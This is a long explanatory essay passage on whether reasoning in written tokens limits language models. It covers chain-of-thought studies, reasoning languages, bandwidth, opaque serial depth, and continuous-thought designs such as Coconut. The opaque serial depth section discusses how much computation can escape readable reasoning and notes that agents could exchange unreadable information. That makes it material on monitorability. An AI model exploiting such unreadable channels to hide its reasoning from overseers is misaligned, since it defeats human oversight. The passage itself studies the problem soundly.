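Learning from text is also different from computing in text. A model's hidden states can hold information that the model fails to put into words. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained models that handle both text and images to draw fictional people's faces from their names alone. The portraits had the right eye colour, hair and accessories, but when the researchers gave the models a name and asked for a description in words, accuracy was barely above the 20% expected from guessing. English can easily express details such as brown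 eyes, so the likely obstacle is that the training rewarded drawing the faces and not describing them.

### Tasks on which thinking in words hurts people

If models resemble people in this respect, chain of thought should hurt their performance on the same tasks where verbal thinking hurts people's. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, using six tasks from psychology in which people do worse after deliberating or explaining. They asked models to answer versions of these tasks both directly and after reasoning. The models are now old, so the scores are of historical interest, but no other study has made the comparison so directly.

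| Task | Result with a direct answer, then with a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar | GPT-4o: 94% correct, then 63% |
| Pick out a second picture of the same face | GPT-4o: 64%, then 51%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 98%, then 95% |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles when the obvious rule has exceptions | GPT-4o: 2.9 passes through the list, then 12.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 2.3, then 6.4 |
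| Spot whether two statements contradict each other | GPT-4o: 53%, then 94%; Gemini 1.5 Pro: 73%, then 68% |
| Judge how much water makes two tilted cups spill at the same angle | No significant change in any model |
| Choose the best of four apartments from long descriptions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 81%, then 95%; Llama 3.1 70B: 43%, then 20% |

(The contradiction scores are for one of three sets of statements, and the apartment scores for the choices with the clearest winner.)

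Liu, Geng and colleagues predicted that a chain of thought would hurt only where the reason for the human failure also applied to models. They expected this in the grammar, face and vehicle tasks. In the apartment task, by contrast, people choose badly after deliberating because they can't remember all the details, whereas the models had every detail in their context. The predictions held up fairly well. Llama did score low on the apartment task, but largely because it often returned no answer. In a poster on the study, Liu, Geng and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and chains of thought, and found that their tasks produced more failures and larger ones. They concede that they had to change the human experiments to suit models, which may be why the harm disappeared in the other three tasks.

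The vehicle task shows most clearly how reasoning first hurt performance. Each vehicle had a unique colour, so a model could get every label right by recalling that colour's label from the previous pass. One other feature predicted the label 80% of the time. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually had all ten labels right by the second or third pass. When it reasoned first, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, apparently because it kept relying on the 80% rule, a mistake people also make when they explain their choices.

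However, GPT-4o could have written a useful chain of thought in one sentence, such as "the red one was in group A last time", because the right answer was in the text. In the face task, the models still had the pictures in their input, whereas people in the verbal overshadowing experiments had to rely on a memory that their own description had disturbed. In both tasks the models wrote the wrong things, which better training could in principle correct.

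Nobody seems to have rerun all six tasks on current models, but several later studies tested similar ones. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) had models work out the rules of altered games, including chess and blackjack, from examples of play. Most models scored above 90% on ordinary rules. On one hidden special rule in chess, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which do not reason at length, scored 55% to 65%, and the reasoning models scored below 25%. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that models with long chains of thought were no better at learning patterns from examples than ordinary models that answered directly, though they used 40 times as many tokens.

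More recent results are mixed. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the individual characters of a text, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.90 when answering directly after one example and 0.82 when reasoning first. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B's score. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, scored above 99% on two of the tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that, on questions about what other people believe, models failed more often when they reasoned for longer. Hard questions may cause both the longer reasoning and the failures, but limiting the number of reasoning tokens also helped, so the length itself seems to have caused some of the failures. A chain of thought can evidently still hurt on some tasks, and how much depends on how the developer trained the model.

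### Changing the language of the chain of thought

Whorf's claim is easier to test on models than on people, because a researcher can make the same model reason in English and then in Swahili. Unless told otherwise, most models reason in English. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B did so for 91% to 99% of questions on one multilingual test, even while answering in the user's language. One exception was Qwen-3-235B-Thinking, which reasoned in the language of the question every time on that test.

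Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six models on 370 mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. Telling a model to reason in a given language often failed. One model, told to reason in French about a French question, wrote English 97% of the time. The researchers then began the chain of thought with a sentence in the desired language, and the model usually continued in that language. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, this raised the share of competition problems on which it used the right language from 46% to 98%, but lowered the share it solved from 26% to 17%. Its accuracy on the easier primary-school problems hardly changed (70% before and 72% after).

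If a model reasons better in English than in Swahili, that doesn't show English is a better language to reason in, because the model has seen far more reasoning in English. A person who speaks only Swahili, by contrast, has had a lifetime of practice in it. In *MazeEval* (2025), most models given instructions in Icelandic could solve only mazes three or four sizes smaller than those they could solve in English, which the paper attributes to the scarcity of Icelandic text.

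*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) supports the same explanation. Jinnai used reinforcement learning to reward a small model, Qwen-3-8B, for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 chains of thought contained any Japanese, the same number as after 4,000. A reward can't strengthen something the model almost never does. A version first trained on a large amount of extra Japanese text switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps. The finished model at best matched models that reasoned in English, and it did worse than its predecessor on tests of Japanese culture and everyday morality, where one might expect reasoning in Japanese to help. Jinnai suspects that training mostly on mathematics and code had weakened its social judgement.

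Matching the reasoning language to the material sometimes helps. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) had a model answer questions from German documents. The model did better when forced to reason in German than in French, although it was generally stronger in French. But it did no worse when left to reason in English. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found English better overall, though the model made some errors because it mistranslated the question.

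The most Whorfian result is that the language a model reasons in can affect how varied its answers are. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models each open-ended question 15 times, varied the language of the reasoning, and always required the answer in English. About 29% of Qwen3-8B's answers were distinct when it reasoned in English, compared with 41% when it reasoned in Hebrew, and its quality rating fell only from 97 to 96 out of 100. Languages might lead a model towards different ideas, or a model might be less predictable in languages it has been trained on less. Another model's quality rating fell from 96 to 89 when it reasoned in Hebrew, which may support the second explanation.

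### Cutting the reasoning short

A chain of thought may also be longer than the model needs. To test this, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write out their full reasoning, then made them answer immediately from only the first 10%, 20% and so on of it. Their paper, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, covers 11 languages and versions of DeepSeek-R1 with up to 32 billion parameters.

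On primary-school problems, the largest model could answer about a fifth correctly in English, French or Chinese with none of its written reasoning. As the researchers restored more of the reasoning, many more answers became correct before the text had stated them. The researchers scored this by combining accuracy at each cut-off point with how rarely the correct answer had already appeared in the text. The largest model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili on the primary-school problems, and 0.06 in English and zero in Swahili on competition problems.

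Some of the early answers were memorised. When the researchers changed one number in the English problems that the model had solved without reasoning, it still gave the old answer in 32% of cases. The true figure is probably lower, because about a tenth of these changes didn't affect the correct answer. But when the researchers reworded the problems without changing the numbers, the model still solved 81%, so memory of the exact wording can't explain most of the successes.

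The results from partial cuts are harder to interpret than those with no text at all. Suppose the pencil problem from earlier is cut just after "399". The answer, 133, has not yet appeared, so a correct reply counts as evidence of latent reasoning, but the text already contains two of the three steps and the model only has to divide by 3. With no text at all, the models solve easy problems internally and fail at hard ones. However, the difficulty of the problems models can solve this way is rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra solved 40-minute problems without written working, which is far beyond anything these smaller models managed.

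*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reached a related result by estimating, at each step, how likely the model was to end up with the right answer. With reasoning switched on, 61% of attempts looked promising from the first step, up from 24% without it. Almost all of the increase came from a fall in the share that never looked promising, not from more attempts recovering partway through. But an attempt can look promising because the model is about to reason well, so this doesn't mean the model could have stopped at the first step.

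Wang (2026) goes further in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, arguing that researchers should by default treat hidden states as the place where reasoning happens and the text as a partial view of it. Wang points out that a chain of thought changes the text, the hidden states and the amount of computing all at once, so we can't tell from a better score which of them mattered. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens give much of the benefit of real reasoning, which suggests that the benefit came from the extra computing. But filler can't record an intermediate result such as 408, so it is unlikely to replace a chain of thought where each step depends on the last. Wang may be right about where the reasoning happens, but a standard transformer would still need text to carry results from one pass to the next.

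### Concepts shared between languages

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same concepts in different languages, whereas one would expect a separate set for each language if it reasoned entirely in English or Chinese. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the model's internal activity while it gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, along with others that determined which language the model wrote in. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as large in Claude 3.5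 Haiku as in a smaller model.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. Within each model, the correct answer became more prominent from layer to layer in a similar way in every language. The hidden states for widely used languages such as German resembled those for English, even on problems the model got wrong. The shared concepts therefore seem to be biased towards English.

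Xu and Zhang found that each reasoning language occupied its own region of Qwen3-8B's hidden states, even in the middle layers, where one would expect the language to matter least. But they averaged the hidden states over whole chains of thought, and a model has to keep track of the language it is writing in, so the averages could differ between languages even if most concepts were shared.

A model's concepts are evidently not tied to the words of one language, which counts against linguistic determinism in models, as the human evidence does in people. But this doesn't show that a model can carry out a long argument without writing it out.

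### Which kind of limit the comparison supports

The comparison with people provides almost no evidence about whether reasoning in text limits what models are capable of. A standard transformer might need text even though S.A. succeeded without it. GPT-4o failed with the vehicles, but it may still have been possible to reach the answer while reasoning in text.

We can learn a little more about efficiency from the human findings. Reasoning in words is wasteful when a model could have answered directly, as with easy arithmetic or patterns it picks up from examples. On harder problems, the words let the model work through steps that a person would take silently. We can only tell whether words are an inefficient way to do this by comparing these models with ones that carry out the steps another way.

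The evidence best supports a limit that comes from learning. Models repeat the human mistake of reasoning their way to an overly neat rule, and they reason worst in the languages they were trained on least. The Japanese experiment is especially strong evidence, because the same reward failed with one version of a model and worked with another that had been trained on more Japanese. If a model can fail to adopt an existing language because it has seen too little of it, it may well also fail to invent a better notation that nobody has written.

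## What can pass through a written token

At the end of each forward pass, a standard transformer reduces a hidden state of thousands of numbers to a single token. This reduction limits how many steps a model can take in a row, but it has little effect on how much the model can remember, and most of the apparent loss of information doesn't matter. People who expect models to stop reasoning in words often cite the reduction because it seems to discard nearly everything the model has just worked out.

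### The bandwidth calculation

If a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) tokens, 17 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any token, so each token carries at most 17 bits. If the same model's hidden states are lists of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each, one hidden state holds 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, which matches the vocabulary size only by coincidence. At 17 bits per token, the model would have to write about 7,700 tokens to spell out one hidden state in full.

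The gap is even wider in ordinary prose. A token carries 17 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely to come next, but a reader of English can often guess the next word. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, a four-letter token would carry about 4 bits, and the ratio would be over 30,000.

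### Why the ratio overstates the loss

At every layer, a transformer stores a record computed from each token's hidden state. It reads these records when it processes later tokens, through an operation called attention. If each record were as large as a hidden state, a 100-layer model writing its 500th token could draw on about 6.5 billion bits. Real models store compressed records, so the true figure is lower. If a model reading a detective story works out that the butler is lying, it can use this conclusion later without writing it down.

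Much of a hidden state is also redundant. Developers often round its numbers to 8 bits or fewer when they run a model, with little effect on the model's answers. A hidden state also contains much that the next step of an argument doesn't need, such as the grammatical role of the current word.

The ratio has a more basic problem. In a standard transformer, the hidden states depend only on the weights and the text so far, so anyone who has both can run the model again and recover every hidden state, apart from small rounding differences. Strictly speaking, then, the model loses no information when it writes a token. But it can lose work, because it may have computed something in its top layers that its lower layers now need and can't access.

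### Up and across, but never down

Attention doesn't solve this problem, because each layer can read only the records made at its own level from the output of the layer below. If each of the three steps in the pencil problem takes 30 of a model's 100 layers, a model that writes no working reaches 133 at layer 90. If the question also asks what each class's pencils cost at 35 pence each, this fourth step needs another 30 layers, and only ten are left.

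Writing more tokens doesn't help if they leave out the result. While processing any later token, even the thousandth, the model can read the stored record that contains 133 only from layer 91 upwards. But if the model writes "133", all 100 layers are available for the multiplication.

The written token is therefore the only route from the top of the network back to the bottom, and each token carries at most 17 bits. That is enough for the pencil problem, since any whole number below 1,000 fits in 10 bits. Larger intermediate results can require many tokens. A table of a million 16-bit numbers would take over 900,000 tokens to write out even at 17 bits per token, and a model that had to revise the whole table at each step would spend nearly all its time copying.

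### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind (2026) showed how to calculate this constraint. They define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation the model can do without passing through a step that people can interpret, such as a written token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, rather than counting layers, because engineers do not agree on what a layer is. They break the model's computation into elementary operations on one or two numbers and count the operations along the longest path. Operations that can happen at the same time count once. For example, adding eight numbers has a depth of 3 because one can add them in four pairs, then add the four sums in two pairs, then add the last two. Their smallest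 worked example is a network with a single input and two layers of four units. The first layer contributes 2 (a multiplication, then a simple function of the result), the second 4, and the output 3, for a total depth of 9.

The same function can have many circuits, so the definition uses the shallowest one. It excludes circuits vastly larger than the model, because a table of every possible question and answer would make any model look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally impractical, so published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Increasing the length of the text from 1,000 tokens to 131,072 raises the largest model's bound by only about 140, or a little over 1%.

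The design of the model makes much more difference. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers a hidden state contains, and S is the length of the text in tokens. For a model with 100 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. If the model feeds back 1,000 continuous thoughts instead of writing, its opaque serial depth becomes 8.6 million. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that opaque serial depth could have no bound for a model with an unreadable memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, because the model could keep adding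 to the same computation.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma model drafts many tokens at once and revises them in rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can't interpret what passes between rounds, and at only 1.1 times if they can.

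Sheffield and colleagues propose, roughly, that a token counts as readable if the model learned its meaning in pretraining and the developer has not since added new symbols or changed the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. Under this rule, a chain of thought that degenerates into gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as readable, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning. The researchers accept this because the rule lets a developer calculate the depth before training starts.

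The measure has other gaps. It counts trivial and important operations equally, and Sheffield and colleagues therefore attribute the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in their definition. It also ignores bandwidth. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) notes that AI agents could directly share parts of their stored records with one another. They might then exchange a great deal of unreadable information with little increase in their opaque serial depth.

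### Shuffling five cups

A shuffling game shows what a model can do with depth and what it can do with text. The model gets a row of five cups, A to E, and a list of 1,000 instructions for rearranging them, such as "swap the first two cups" or "move the last cup to the front". It must work out the final order. Each rearrangement is called a permutation, so the task is to compose 1,000 permutations.

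A model that writes can record the order of the cups after each instruction. ABCDE becomes BACDE after the swap, and then EBACD when the last cup moves to the front. Each step is easy, and the model can use all its layers on each one. A list of 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 written steps, and a list twice as long takes 2,000. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so an order fits in 7 bits, less than half of what one token can carry. The other 131,000 or so bits of a hidden state wouldn't help with this task.

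A model that answers at once needs a different method, such as merging instructions. Whatever order the cups are in beforehand, the two instructions above together put the fifth cup first, followed by the second, first, third and fourth, so the model can merge them without knowing what came earlier. It can merge all 1,000 instructions into 500 in one round, then those into 250 in the next, and so on, until a single rearrangement remains after ten rounds. If each round took five layers, 50 layers would be enough, and a model with 100 layers could handle at most just over a million instructions. Doubling the list adds only one round for this model, while the writing model needs another pass for every added instruction.

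Some problems do not seem to have such a shortcut. In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed a puzzle in which the solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeats this millions of times. The puzzle is meant to take a set amount of time however many computers the solver has, because each squaring depends on the result of the previous one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the more practical example of planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. If a widely believed conjecture is true, shallow circuits cannot do this in general, and a model could probably do little of it in one forward pass.

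### How much the written steps add

The theory behind these examples concerns what happens as the input gets longer while the model stays the same. Without a chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve if their gates can count their inputs and their size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The class includes sorting a list, multiplying two very long numbers and composing shuffles of four cups.

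Tracking five shuffled cups is harder. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, any fixed transformer, however well trained, fails at some list length.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how writing tokens before answering changes what a transformer can compute. The change depends on how fast the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input, n.

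| Written tokens | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (10 tokens for an input of 1,000, 20 for a million) | At most slightly more, and nothing that needs more than a very small memory |
| About n | Also any problem that one can solve by reading the input once and keeping track of a fixed number of possible situations, such as the 120 orders of five cups |
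| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the model's numbers become slightly more precise as the input grows, and they idealise the way it attends to earlier tokens. The results in the last two rows also require a small change to how the layers rescale their inputs. More importantly, the theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them. There is some evidence that training can find them for the cups. In 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained small transformers to compose permutations of five objects. Even very shallow models learned the task when they wrote out the intermediate results, but they did badly when they had to answer immediately.

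The last row of the table bears on the limit of power, the claim that some results are out of reach however much a model writes. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts, or by running its layers repeatedly, is still a program on an ordinary computer. If the number of passes is at most some power of n, the whole computation takes polynomial time. In this idealised setting, at least, for every problem that latent reasoning can solve, there is therefore a transformer that could also solve it by writing.

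Written reasoning could still be very inefficient, because a power of n can be a huge number of tokens. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n³ is a trillion. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, each token the model writes records one step of a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time. Nobody would call this thinking in words. The theorem therefore supports the claim that written symbols in general are powerful, but it doesn't establish how much of that power a model keeps if it has to write readable English.

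### Where latent reasoning wins, and where it doesn't

Merrill and Sabharwal later studied transformers whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). Such a transformer can track the five cups and tell whether a route connects two points on a map, however many roads the route uses. To match it, a transformer of fixed depth would have to write a number of tokens that grows faster than this logarithm, or widen its hidden states at a rate that soon becomes impossible. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained models on tasks like the cups, the depth the models needed grew with the input's length much as the theory predicted.

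*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) found that latent reasoning is more efficient than chain of thought on problems that can be split into parts and solved in parallel. It counts both continuous thoughts and looped transformers as latent. In the cups example, a looped transformer can merge every pair of instructions in the list at once each time it runs its layers. A model that writes adds only one token per pass, so after ten tokens it has recorded the results of at most ten steps.

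However, a looped transformer's memory stays the same size no matter how many times it loops, while a model that writes gains a new set of stored records with every token. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025), an earlier comparison, leaves to future work the question of how much this fixed memory limits looped transformers.

In Xu and Sato's comparison, models that reason in text did better than latent models at approximate counting. An example is estimating how many ways a group of people can be divided into roommate pairs when only some of them are willing to share with each other. Counting exactly is impractical for large groups, but one can estimate the answer by generating many arrangements at random. A model that writes has a source of randomness because the software picks each token by chance, according to the model's probabilities. The latent models in the comparison always do the same thing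 given the same input.

This advantage comes more from randomness than from language. A developer could presumably give a latent model the same ability by adding random numbers to its hidden states. It is also unclear how often randomness is essential, since most theorists expect that polynomial-time algorithms can do without it and need little extra computation. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists new results from October 2026, including a proof of the corresponding statement for computers with very little memory. It also lists a fast randomised method for the room-sharing problem, so randomness is at least convenient for that problem.

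For a developer, the result about parallel problems is probably the more important of the two, but it is easy to overstate. Xu and Sato count steps, and a step of one model may take more computation than a step of the other. *To CoT or To Loop?* leaves a comparison of the actual amount of arithmetic to future work. Many real problems also mix parallel and sequential work. A model can check twenty possible causes of a bug in parallel, but following one cause through a program may take many steps that each depend on the last.

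### The AI proofs of 2026 as a test

The theorems allow text to be very inefficient, so in practice it could still stop models at some level of difficulty. But models that reason by writing have solved some problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which suggests that this level is not close to the limit of what people can do.

They continued to advance in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of Astra, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. In September, OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying this took the agents about 88 hours. OpenAI released 372 more results on 6 October. The computer scientist Aaronson singles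 out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for as long as he had known her.

In November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, along with a version for a computer to check. This means the fastest way to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page argument. According to the argument, if a faster method existed, one could use it to compress certain networks repeatedly until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

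Whether these proofs are evidence against a limit on written reasoning depends on how the models found them, and little has been published about that. OpenAI published a model's narration of its thinking for each of the August results. For the October release, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives ten summaries of the model's reasoning and reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A narration or summary can leave out or tidy up what the model wrote to itself. Neither announcement describes the model's architecture or how much of the work took place in text. Aaronson and Maier write mainly about the mathematics.

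Indirect evidence suggests that much of the reasoning behind the August results passed through written tokens. OpenAI said the tokens used to find the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, which suggests that the model processed many millions of them. Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's present models, which include Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn reports that part of Astra loops its layers, but if Pachocki is right, the looping cannot have added much depth. The model could then take only a limited number of sequential steps between one token and the next. Any longer chain of dependent steps had to pass through the tokens, at about 17 bits each.

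This is good evidence that the narrow channel did not prevent the model from doing research mathematics. But the tokens may not have been readable English, and a few very difficult steps may have happened inside single forward passes. The argument is weaker for the October and November results because they came from later internal models, and it isn't clear that Pachocki's statement applies to those.

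Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. The finished argument, from axioms to theorem, can therefore be written as text, whatever went on inside the models.

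Yet a proof records very little of the search that led to it. A mathematician may find a proof by picturing shapes and then write it down in symbols, and a model could do something similar in its hidden states. Lean is also very different from ordinary language, and even the prose proofs can be very hard to follow. Moshkovitz called the code at the centre of the Unique Games proof "alien craziness" and said that nobody could read the paper without help from AI. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. People have since come to understand at least one of them. According to Maier, several mathematicians have re-proved OpenAI's fast method for multiplying matrices, one of them by an independent argument.

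The proofs show that models of this kind can work out more than most people expected a year earlier. They don't show the limit of what these models can work out, or how much extra computing the writing required. A model that reasoned in vectors might have found the same proofs with a tenth of the computing, or might not have found them.

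## Feeding vectors back in place of words

Models that reason in vectors already exist, but they are much smaller than the ones that found the proofs of 2026. The best-known design is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built it at Meta by making a simple change to the standard transformer (*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, 2024).

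### How Coconut works

To feed a written token back into a standard model, the software looks up the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the first layer. Coconut skips the token and passes the model's last hidden state directly to the first layer as the next input, which is possible because the hidden state is as long as an embedding. This gives the model a second route from the last layer back to the first, which can carry far more than the 17 bits of a token.

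When Coconut gets a question, the software adds a marker that switches the model from text to vectors. The model then runs a fixed number of forward passes, each with the previous pass's hidden state as its newest input. A second marker switches the model back to text, and the model writes the answer.

A pretrained model has never received its own hidden states as input, so Hao and colleagues started with written solutions and replaced the steps in stages. For the pencil problem, the model would first learn to write all three steps. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace "17 × 24 = 408", and training scores only the text that follows, which begins "408 − 9 = 399". To get this right, the model has to work out 408 without writing it. Four continuous thoughts then replace the first two steps, and so on until only the answer is left in text. Training rewards the vectors only for helping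 the model predict the remaining text, so they don't have to translate the missing steps.

### The first results

Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic tests about invented categories, with questions such as "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" ProsQA has more dead-end branches. The figures in brackets are the average numbers of tokens and vectors.

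| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% (25) | 98.8% (93) | 77.5% (49) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8) | 99.8% (9) | 97.0% (14) |
| Same stages, with a blank "pause" token for each vector | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Questions and answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |

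(Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* gave 98.8% for both methods on ProntoQA. The current version of the paper has 99.8% for Coconut.)

Coconut did at least as well as written reasoning on both logic tests, using about a tenth of the tokens on one and under a third on the other. But the two control models did just as well without any continuous thoughts. As *BDH-CQ* (2026) also points out, most of the gain on these tests came from removing the written steps in stages. A single forward pass of GPT-2 was evidently enough to answer nearly all the ProsQA questions, but training on answers alone had failed to teach the model how. That failure was a limit of learning and had little to do with whether the model reasoned in words or vectors.

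On arithmetic, by contrast, written reasoning did better than the vectors. The vectors still helped, since Coconut scored 10 points higher than the model with pause tokens.

Coconut also gained little from more computation. Compared with answering directly, it raised GSM8K scores on larger Llama models from 26.0% to 31.7% with 3 billion weights, but only from 42.2% to 43.6% with 8 billion. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) increased the number of vectors from 6 to 21, and accuracy stayed between 31% and 34%. This is a serious weakness because written reasoning usually improves when a model can write more.

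### One vector, several routes

Hao and colleagues noticed that after one continuous thought, the model often gave substantial probability to several possible next steps. They suggested that a vector can keep several lines of reasoning open, while a written token commits the model to one. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this suggestion in *Reasoning by Superposition*.

Suppose a map has one-way roads from S to A and B, from A to C, from B to D, and from D to T. No road leads from any of these towns to U. Can a traveller from S reach T or U? A model that writes out its reasoning could follow one route at a time, writing "A, C", finding a dead end, then going back and writing "B, D, T". It could also list every town it can reach, which takes at least one token per town.

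A model with continuous thoughts can hold all the towns it has reached in one vector. In the proof, each town v has an embedding **u**ᵥ at right angles to all the others, and the thought after c steps is

**t**_c = (1/√|V_c|) × the sum of **u**ᵥ over all towns v in V_c

Here V_c is the set of towns within c roads of the start, and |V_c| is the number of towns in that set. The first thought is a blend of S, A and B, the second adds C and D, and the third adds T. The model then compares the third thought with each candidate. The third thought's overlap with T is 1/√6, or about 0.41, and its overlap with U is zero, so the answer is T.

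Two layers are enough to perform each step. The first copies the start and end of every road into one place. In the second, the current thought attends to all the roads that start from a town it contains, and adds the towns where those roads end. A final operation removes noise and evens out the towns' weights.

The number of vectors this takes is at most the graph's diameter, which is the number of roads on the shortest route between the two towns farthest apart. For a fixed-depth transformer that writes text, the best known method uses a number of tokens that grows with the square of the number of towns. With 1,000 towns and a diameter of 10, that means at most 10 vectors, compared with something like a million tokens. But Zhu and colleagues leave open whether text needs that many. Each of their vectors must also contain roughly as many numbers as there are towns in the vocabulary, so one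 vector can't hold an unlimited search.

They then trained a two-layer model from scratch on a version of ProsQA. With continuous thoughts, it was almost always right. A two-layer model that wrote out its reasoning scored about 75%, and a twelve-layer one 83%, where guessing would give 50%. The vectors did contain blends of reachable categories, although the model was trained only on correct routes. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) develops a theory of how training produces these blends. But the text models were also trained only on correct routes, so they had no examples of a written search to learn from. A text model trained to list every reachable category would have been a fairer comparison.

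### Later designs

CODI, a 2025 method, skips the stages. It trains one model as both a teacher, which writes out its reasoning, and a student, which has to reach the same answer using a fixed number of continuous thoughts. Training also pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's, so that the vectors affect the model much as the written steps would. CODI beats Coconut on arithmetic but trails written reasoning. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), it scored 55.9% on GSM8K, against 68.4% for written reasoning. The gap depends on the setup. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports that CODI reached 94% of written reasoning's accuracy at twice the speed, and that a newer method reached 97% at nearly four times the speed.

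Another design, Soft Thinking, needs no training. If a model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "subtract" 40%, the software feeds back a soft token, which is a blend of the two embeddings in those proportions. A soft token stays close to the inputs the model was trained on, while a raw hidden state may not.

In practice, a soft token is often almost entirely one ordinary token. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) examined the soft tokens of the reasoning model QwQ-32B. On average, they were about as mixed as a blend of 96% one token and 4% another. Many of the tokens that were truly mixed blended punctuation marks or prepositions rather than different ways to solve the problem. Replacing a soft token with its most probable ordinary token barely changed the model's hidden states.

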